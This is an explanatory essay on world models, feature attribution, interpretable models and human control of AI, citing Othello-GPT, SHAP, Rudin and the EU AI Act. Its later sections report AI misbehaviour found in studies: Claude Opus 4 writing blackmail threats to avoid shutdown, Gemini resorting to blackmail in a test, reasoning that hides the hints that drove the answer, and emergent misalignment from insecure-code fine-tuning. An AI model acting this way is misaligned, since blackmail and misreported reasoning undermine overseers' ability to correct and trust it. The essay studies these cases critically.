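Researchers use the term "world model" for several different things, as Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out. Three of them matter here. If sₜ is the state of the environment at time t, a network may

- track the state, which means that its activations contain sₜ, such as the current board;
- encode how states usually change, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ);
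- encode the effects of interventions, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, do(a)), where a is something that someone does to the environment.

A weather model could track air pressure and the barometer needle and predict how they usually change together, but still predict incorrectly what happens when someone pushes the needle.

| System | Tracks the state | Encodes how states change | Encodes the effects of interventions |
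|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes, according to probes and edits | Yes, in nearly all tests | Yes, for replaced moves and edited discs |
| Othello-GPT, championship games | Roughly, according to probes | Not consistently | Poorly, for replaced moves |
| Route predictors, shortest routes | Yes, according to probes | Along ordinary routes | Poorly, for replaced turns |
| Route predictor, random routes | Yes, according to probes | Mostly, with some false streets | Mostly, for replaced turns |
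| Large orbit predictor | Partly, according to probes | Accurate orbits, but no sign of Newton's law | Not tested |
| Small orbit predictors | Yes, since they receive positions directly | Force or ellipses, according to probes only | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Intermediate facts, according to edits | Not tested | Not tested for causes in the world |

The entries for change and intervention in the Othello and route models rest mainly on behaviour, so the best support for the structure criterion is Othello-GPT's editable board. When researchers flipped a disc in the network's internal board, its predicted moves changed as the legal moves would if a real disc were flipped. This is knowledge of how legal moves depend on the board, although the researchers had to make the edit themselves and gave the network no description of it.

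Othello-GPT is also a clearer test of argument A than a commercial chatbot, because its developers trained it only to predict and never by reward. It shows that such training can produce internal structure that mirrors dependence in an environment and drives the output. But its most successful version learned from random moves, which are a kind of experiment, so premise A2, that the data contain only correlations, does not hold for it. Othello also has only 64 squares and exact rules that a list of moves can reveal. The weather has no such rules and no record of random interventions, so Othello-GPT's success does not show that AIFS has learned causes in the same way.

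## How explaining a model differs from explaining the world

People who ask why a model forecast a storm may want to know either how the model arrived at the forecast or why a storm is likely. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that machine-learning researchers usually use "explanation" to mean an answer to the first question, and considers the word misleading.

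### Four combinations

In the example of dogs and walking, a regression, which fits a simple formula to data, would give

chance of walking = 0.2 + 0.6 × dog

where dog is 1 for households that own a dog and 0 for the rest. Anyone can explain its outputs. But the 0.6 is the effect of owning a dog only if dogs cause walking. If living near a park causes both, the effect is zero, and studying the formula more closely cannot show which is true.

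An opaque model can also give a good estimate of a causal effect. Suppose the council gives out dogs by lottery, and researchers train a network with millions of parameters to predict who will walk, based on who won a dog and many other facts about each household. If the network predicts accurately, the average difference between its predictions with and without a dog is a good estimate of the dog's effect on walking, even if nobody can explain how the network computes those predictions.

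| | Right about causes | Wrong about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | The formula, if dogs cause walking | The same formula, if living near a park causes both |
| Opaque | An accurate network trained on the results of the lottery | The networks that detected COVID-19 partly from the markers on X-rays |

### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, or features. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It measures how much the model's average output changes when one feature is fixed at its actual value, and averages this over every order in which the features could be fixed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for feature j as

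Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set J of features that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J have their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data.

Suppose a model forecasts storms from a barometer needle and whether the sky is cloudy. It gives a 90% chance of a storm if the needle is low and the sky is cloudy, 50% if only the needle is low, and 10% otherwise. The needle is low on half of all days, the sky is cloudy on half, and the two are independent. Today the needle is low and the sky is cloudy, so the forecast is 90%.

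| Features fixed at today's values | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Needle | 70% |
| Sky | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

Fixing the needle first raises the average forecast from 40% to 70%, or 30 points. Fixing it after the sky raises the forecast from 50% to 90%, or 40 points. The needle's attribution is the average of those two increases, 35 points. The same calculation gives the sky 15 points. The two attributions add up to the 50-point difference between today's forecast and the average forecast.

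The barometer needle matters most to the model's forecast. Pushing the needle up to "fair" would lower the predicted chance of a storm from 90% to 10%, but the storm would be just as likely as before.

### Attributions that mislead a business

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the documentation for the SHAP software, shows how this mistake could affect a company. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They then trained a model made of many small decision trees on eight features and used SHAP to explain it. Discounts, advertising and reported bugs had the largest attributions.

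| Feature | Model's prediction when the feature is higher | True effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Renewal more likely | None |
| Discount | Renewal less likely | Renewal slightly more likely |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | Renewal more likely | None |
| Strength of the regional economy | Renewal more likely | Renewal more likely |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and tend to renew. The sales staff offer the largest discounts to customers who seem uninterested. The company aims its advertising at heavy users and people with a recent upgrade, who would probably renew anyway. Only the economy's attribution matches its true effect, because in the simulation the economy is unrelated to the other causes of renewal.

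SHAP described the model correctly, and the model would be useful for forecasting revenue. But it would be a mistake to use the attributions to decide what to change. A company that did so would cut its discounts and buy more advertising, and might even treat bugs as beneficial.

Feature attributions can also understate the effect of a real cause. In the simulation, sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, and the model splits the effect of the calls between the two features. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) shows that importance scores can rate a variable as unimportant even when it is strongly correlated with the outcome. This can happen if the variable affects the outcome only through another variable in the model, because the first variable then adds nothing to the prediction, so a low attribution is not evidence that a variable has no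 effect.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the result for advertising with a method called double machine learning. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes its simplest form with two equations:

y = θT + g(X) + E₁

T = m(X) + E₂

Here y is renewal, T is advertising, X is the set of other features, E₁ and E₂ are random variation, and θ is the effect of advertising. One model predicts advertising and another predicts renewal, both from the other features. The method then checks whether customers who got more advertising than predicted also renewed more than predicted. The method correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect. But when Dillon and colleagues applied it to discounts, it still found a large negative effect, because the data did not record how much each customer needed the product.

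The two prediction models can be as opaque as any other. To draw a causal conclusion, people have to assume that X includes every confounder. Buijsman cites a study of oil spills as a successful use. It estimated that chemical dispersants slow the natural breakdown of oil in less salty water and speed it up in saltier water.

### When the explanation does not match the model

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes between a phenomenon, a model that approximates it, and an explanation that approximates the model. In the subscription example, the explanation matched the model but the model did not match the causes of renewal. Explanations that researchers produce after training can also fail to match the model.

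A common way to explain an image classifier's output is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect it. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for such maps: replacing the network's learned parameters with random numbers, and training the network on randomly shuffled labels. Both destroy what the network had learned about the images, so a map that explains what it learned should change. Some widely used methods failed these checks. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Such maps show which part of the image affects the output but not how the network uses it. They can still suggest what to investigate, as a heatmap did with the horse classifier's source tag.

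*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit for SHAP and similar methods. The theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Second, if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each attribution is the same as if that feature were considered alone.

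An attribution compares an applicant with the average and does not show which change would raise the applicant's score. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 60, when the average score is 50. The attribution to income has to be +10, whether earning slightly more would raise or lower the score.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, provided they are flexible enough, as most neural networks are. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. For any rule that decides this from the attribution alone, let a be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models where the output increases, and b the lowest among models where it decreases. Then

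a + b ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin.

This is a worst-case result, and the models that training produces might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing when used to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that consider only small changes sometimes did better on data in tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Changing the feature many times and recording the model's output is more reliable. This experiment on the model answers the user's question directly, but it provides no information about the effect of changing income in the world.

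Günther and colleagues asked when an explanation allows any firm conclusion about a model's other predictions. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour that the prediction alone did not. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Several other methods show the same pattern, which supports the researchers' conjecture that only simple models allow informative explanations for every case. They add that this limit may matter little to a programmer looking for errors, but matters more to someone who needs a reliable explanation of a legal decision.

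### Whether models describe their own reasoning accurately

Language models can explain their answers, and many write out their reasoning first. This text is also an output of the model, and it need not describe the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

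In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers used a test that does not require looking inside the model. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. If a model's answer changed when a hint was added, the hint was probably the cause. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

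These results show that plausible reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but the percentages do not describe current systems because both models are now old. Leaving out a hint also doesn't mean the rest of the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. When a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps must contribute to the answer.

A chatbot can correctly explain why low pressure leads to storms while giving a false account of how it reached that answer. The correct explanation is evidence that the chatbot meets the statement criterion of causal understanding, which is to give correct causal facts. Its account of its own reasoning is weak evidence that it meets the structure criterion, which concerns what happens inside the model.

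### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should stop using black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions, and instead use models simple enough to understand directly. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong about the black box 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misidentify the reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so if COMPAS uses these in a more complicated way than the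 formula allowed, some of their effect could have appeared in the formula as an effect of race. An explanation fitted to a model's outputs is itself a predictive model, so it can rely on correlations that don't reflect what causes those outputs.

Rudin's alternative is a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff entered each piece wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

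The comparison shows that a court does not need COMPAS to get this level of accuracy. It is weaker evidence against complicated machine-learning models because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it might be interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules also predict only who will be arrested, not whether a job, treatment or supervision would prevent the arrest.

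Rudin disputes critics' common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate, calling it a myth for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data. Other evidence is more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, although using an interpretable model reduced accuracy only to a limited extent. Interpretable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, reports that those designed to produce the most compact models took significantly longer to train.

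A model that looks simple may not be easier for its users to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites experiments by Bell and colleagues in two areas of public policy, where interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

Oh defends explanations made after the fact as a source of hypotheses about nature. Scientists often learn from simplified models that are partly false, and an imperfect explanation of a network can similarly suggest a hypothesis, which they can then test by other means. This is compatible with much of Rudin's argument, since a bad explanation does less harm when a scientist can discard the hypothesis after an experiment than when it may send a defendant to jail. But the main evidence about causes then comes from the experiment rather than the explanation.

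### Sullivan and the link between model and world

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is "link uncertainty" rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan's first example is a transparent model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The coins ended up segregated, even though the rule didn't require a majority of a coin's neighbours to be of its own type. The model showed how segregation could arise, but finding out whether it did arise this way requires evidence about people's actual preferences and moves.

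Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong: doctors already know how a mole's appearance relates to cancer |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Mixed: some predictions may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating websites | Weak: grooming and photographic conventions affect the predictions |

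The third network's developers suggested that its accuracy supported a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. Sullivan replies that grooming has nothing to do with these hormones, so the network cannot explain the origins of sexual orientation. Doctors can learn more from the first network, although it is no easier to explain. All three networks are about equally opaque, so opacity cannot account for the difference.

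The comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but it does not show that opacity makes no difference. Testing that would require comparing models that have equally good evidence but differ in opacity. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, whose criticisms Buijsman endorses, object that evidence about the link and opacity are hard to separate. Sullivan points out that a climate scientist can use a program that computes factorials without knowing how it does so. Räz and Beisbart reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a short description of the function that a neural network computes. If scientists do not know which features a network relies on, they cannot rule out that it succeeds because of a misleading correlation. Identifying those features would reduce link uncertainty, but it would also mean understanding the network better.

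Räz and Beisbart accept that opaque networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations, but they deny that accurate prediction is enough to explain why something happens. Beisbart develops this point in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* with the example of neural networks that forecast the weather almost as well as an ECMWF model, although their developers used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. To understand why a storm came, a scientist needs an explanation, good reason to accept it, and the ability to draw further conclusions from it. A network might contain such an explanation, but scientists usually cannot tell whether it does.

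Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that what scientists lack is knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns a network finds. This fits the skin cancer example, where good evidence that a certain pattern on a mole indicates cancer does not explain how the cancer produces the pattern.

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan also qualifies the original claim, accepting that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency about the model's inferences when mistakes would do more harm.

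### Opacity as evidence about causal understanding

Opacity would be evidence that a model lacks causal understanding only if opaque models lacked it more often than explainable ones. The pneumonia project does not support that idea, because even its explainable models learned the misleading asthma pattern.

Opacity also depends on what people know. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board guided its moves before researchers discovered how to read it. Their discovery made the network less opaque but did not change what it had learned. When a model is opaque, people lack the evidence to apply the structure criterion, so they have to judge the model by its answers and actions. This leaves them less certain whether it has causal understanding, but does not justify concluding that it has none.

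Causal structure can make a model easier to explain. If each part of a weather model represented one physical process, explaining the model would also explain the weather, and meteorologists could check each part separately. Rudin lists causality among the constraints that can make a model interpretable. But a correct causal model with ten thousand interacting variables would still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

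Researchers can also correctly explain what causes a model's predictions when the model is wrong about the world. Buijsman describes an experiment on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in which the task was to determine whether a price fell within a given range. Researchers proposed simple causal diagrams of how the model did this and tested them by intervening on the network. The diagrams predicted its behaviour correctly in 85% of cases. Buijsman notes that, for a model that had learned the asthma pattern, the same method would produce a diagram accurate about the model but wrong about the patients. Researchers can run as many experiments on a network as they like, so they may find it easier to learn what causes its predictions than what causes the outcomes it predicts.

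## Whether human control requires explanation

According to argument B, people control a model that nobody can fully explain, because they choose how to train it and where to use it, and can repeat the process. "Control" can mean three things here:

- *Choice*: deciding how to make a model and what to use it for.
- *Stopping*: being able to halt, withdraw or replace it.
- *Steering*: being able to foresee what it will do in new conditions, and to change that in an intended direction.

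In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener picks the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. The gardener can usually pull the plant up, though not if it has spread into the neighbour's garden. Argument B has a similar pattern. It is strong for choice and depends on circumstances for stopping. For steering, its premises can all be true while its conclusion is false.

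### Choosing how to make and use a model

Control in the sense of choice follows from premise B2, that people choose the training and the deployment. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The Black Box Myth* that AI companies make their products seem more mysterious than they are. The training data, the safeguards and the system prompt (hidden instructions that developers add to a user's text) are design decisions. Elon Musk promised that the chatbot Grok would seek the truth about the universe. According to Salvaggio, Grok stood out at its launch because of a sentence in its system prompt instructing it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

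Salvaggio concedes that engineers have no precise control over the connections a network learns, which limits what their choices can achieve. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 wrote blackmail threats to an engineer who planned to shut it down. In another, it reported a fictional fraud to the authorities. Salvaggio explains both results as text that fitted the prompt, and the testers had written prompts that invited dramatic behaviour. This explanation fits both outcomes, but nobody could have used it to predict what the model would do in a third scenario.

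### Stopping a model

Some differences in how easily an organisation can withdraw a model have nothing to do with how well anyone can explain it. ECMWF could withdraw its weather model AIFS and still issue forecasts, because it also runs a physics-based model. A bank that had dismissed its credit officers would find it harder to switch off its scoring model. A company that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

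Stopping a model in time also requires someone or something to notice that it is failing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe many ways to keep control of AI systems without having a person approve every action. They expect such approval to become a rubber stamp, or systems that require it to lose out to cheaper, less safe ones. Their alternatives include audits, real-time monitoring, and "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They also recommend limiting a system's access to what its task requires and making its actions reversible.

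Forecasters could build a circuit breaker for AIFS that switches to the physics-based model whenever the two models' wind speeds differ by more than a set amount. They would not need to explain either model. But the rule would miss errors that both models share and errors in quantities that nobody thought to compare. Reversing a decision also cannot always undo the harm, as when a patient dies after a hospital sends them home.

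### Why choice does not guarantee steering

Researchers added padding around photographs, and their network learned to recognise aeroplanes by that padding. They did not foresee this shortcut, although they could have removed the padding, retrained the network or switched the network off. They had all the powers that B2 and B3 describe, so those powers do not guarantee that people can steer a network.

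A full explanation of a model would not guarantee that people could steer it either. It would help them predict the model's outputs, but they would also need causal knowledge of the world to predict its mistakes. Suppose a model's only rule is "if the barometer needle is low, forecast a storm". Anyone who knows the rule can foresee that the model will forecast a storm if someone pushes the needle down. To foresee that the forecast will be wrong, they must also know that needles do not cause storms.

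Human control does not always require an explanation. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers mainly need to predict when a weapon will and will not work. Wood compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles, whose handlers work with them without fully explaining their behaviour. On this view, explanations mostly serve designers and the people who investigate faults, and may make users overconfident. However, predictions based on experience are less reliable in conditions that are new to both the handler and the animal.

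### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted humans to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that taking part in a decision is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but may have no idea what they are deciding. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

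The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts. It draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose a weapon has a detector that reports whether children are near a target. The detector tracks their presence if

- it would report children if there were any, and
- it would not report children if there were none.

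If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the weapon must also respond to that reason.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

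Tracking depends on what a system would do if the facts were different, so accuracy on past cases does not establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that perfectly distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

An opaque model can meet the tracking condition because the condition concerns how a system responds, not how it works inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for machine-learning systems that are right only with some probability, provided they are reliable enough for their purpose. People can make tracking easier by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly could still meet the condition in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

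Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a system's responsiveness be demonstrable, which is harder to achieve with an opaque model. Testers can check whether an image classifier relies on snow by showing it photographs of huskies in the snow, but they first have to suspect that snow matters. A heatmap that highlights the background could lead them to suspect this, so even a partial explanation can improve the tests.

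The tracing condition does not require anyone to explain each output. A meteorologist could meet the condition by knowing when AIFS performs badly and accepting responsibility for relying on it. It is much harder for anyone to know the capabilities and effects of a chatbot that accepts almost any request. The choices in B2 do not solve this, because a team can make every decision about a model without any member understanding what it can do.

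Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is to blame.

### How far reliability can replace explanation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque system if it is reliable. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, evidence of reliability could include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results do not depend on a poor simplification in the model, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Explanations can add to this evidence but cannot replace it. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second too.

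Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although many could not explain how a scanner works. But doctors rely on engineers who can explain it. The comparison shows that the user of a machine does not need an explanation, but not that a machine is equally safe when nobody has one.

They also distinguish between trusting a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, so doctors still have to weigh the risks themselves. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several critics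 questioned whether reliability could be an alternative to transparency.

If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing all of n independent tests drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in use is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still plausibly be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

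Now suppose that a share s of real uses is unlike anything in the tests, and that the model fails in a fraction q of those. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − s) · p + s · q

If s is 1% and q is unknown, the overall rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.1% + 1% × 100%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the limit from the tests. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit on p but give no information about q.

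People can reduce this uncertainty without explaining the model, for example by testing it in unusual conditions or by using it only in familiar ones. They still have to recognise which conditions are familiar. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that supports cancer treatment decisions, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

An explanation can reveal a weakness before any test does. Once researchers knew that the horse classifier relied on a source tag, they could predict when it would fail.

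### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Some medical ethicists compare opaque models to drugs that doctors used before anyone knew how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before scientists discovered how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

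The comparison is sound for a model with one narrow task, if researchers test the model as they would a drug. They could randomly assign some doctors to use it and others to work without it, then compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, whatever correlations the model relies on. High accuracy on old records is much weaker evidence, since the pneumonia model achieved it despite its misleading asthma pattern. The readable version of that model revealed the danger before anyone used the model, whereas a trial might have revealed it only after some patients had died.

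The comparison is much weaker for general-purpose systems.

| | Lithium | Model for one diagnosis | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | A few illnesses | One task | Almost any request |
| Changes to the product | None: the chemical stays the same | Each time developers retrain it | With each new version |
| Share of uses that a trial can cover | Most | Most, at similar hospitals | A small part |
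| Different behaviour during tests | No | Unlikely | Possible |

Doctors also understand lithium better than the comparison suggests. They do not know exactly how it steadies a patient's mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they can predict that dehydration, or a drug that slows its removal, may raise lithium to a dangerous level. This partial explanation helps them foresee harm in new conditions. Similarly, developers may not need to explain everything about a model, but they need to understand the parts that could cause serious failures.

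### The dispute over advanced AI

Amodei argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they do not understand the mechanisms that would produce it. They can find "jailbreaks", ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trying them. Behavioural tests are especially unreliable for detecting deceit, much as one cannot identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

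Amodei's remedy is to examine a model's internal workings for problems, much like a brain scan. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for examining the model's internals. This shows that such tools can help, but not that they were necessary. By then, researchers had identified over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small one may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic aimed for these methods to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

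Amodei accepts that people can control some systems without being able to explain them in detail. In a footnote, he lists economies among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, only at the level of principles. He argues that this level of control is not enough for AI systems that act with great autonomy and affect the whole economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations do not give an untested system power over important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could do anything worse. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. But they add that how much this helps depends partly on investment in interpretability, so this part of their reply relies on the kind of explanation Amodei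 wants.

Gradual deployment gives people evidence about how a system behaves. The evidence is weaker if later tasks differ greatly from earlier ones, or if the system behaves differently when it has more power. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on their expectation that AI will not become much more capable than people who use it. They predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, human overseers become a weaker safeguard, because a system might persuade them not to intervene.

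The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan respond that society can become more resilient, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such defences can limit the damage when a model behaves unexpectedly, even if nobody foresaw the harm in detail, but they do not help anyone control the model.

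Kapoor and Narayanan do not assume that current systems are reliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper they coauthored with others suggests measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require anyone to explain everything a model does. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to

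- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it if necessary;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act therefore explicitly covers stopping. It also supports steering by requiring overseers to know the system's limits, but a stop button is easier to provide than this knowledge. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

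The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

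Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

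A lender can produce such an explanation even for an opaque model by changing the customer's recorded income or debts and running the model again. But the explanation covers only one decision, so a lender could comply with the ruling and still be unable to predict how its model will score people in a recession.

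## How far training and deployment are controlled in practice

A chatbot's developers choose its training data, its training objective, which answers to reward, and when to stop training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers make such choices when updating ChatGPT. They start with a model that can already predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, they then reward the model's answers using several signals, which may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. The developers decide how much weight each signal gets.

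People control training and deployment in the sense that they make these decisions. Steering the result is harder, and several experiments show how far it can depart from what the developers intended.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved chatbots on conversations where the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

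Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational. So the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the effect. What the conversation implied about why the assistant had supplied them also mattered.

Betley and colleagues had full control over the training data. A developer who tested only the skill being trained would have seen the expected result and missed the wider change in the model's behaviour.

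*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to an erosion of the models' earlier safety training. The result for secure code does not fit a simple version of this explanation, in which any further training weakens the earlier lessons. According to OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found internal features linked to toxic outputs, which they describe as harmful "personas", and developed ways to detect, control and reverse the change. This partial explanation improved steering, since developers can now check for these features. But it came after the experiment, and nobody had a particular reason to look for the features before then.

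### Traits that survive filtering

Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting the training examples that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to keep it out of a model. Their team at Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotion, confused dates, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

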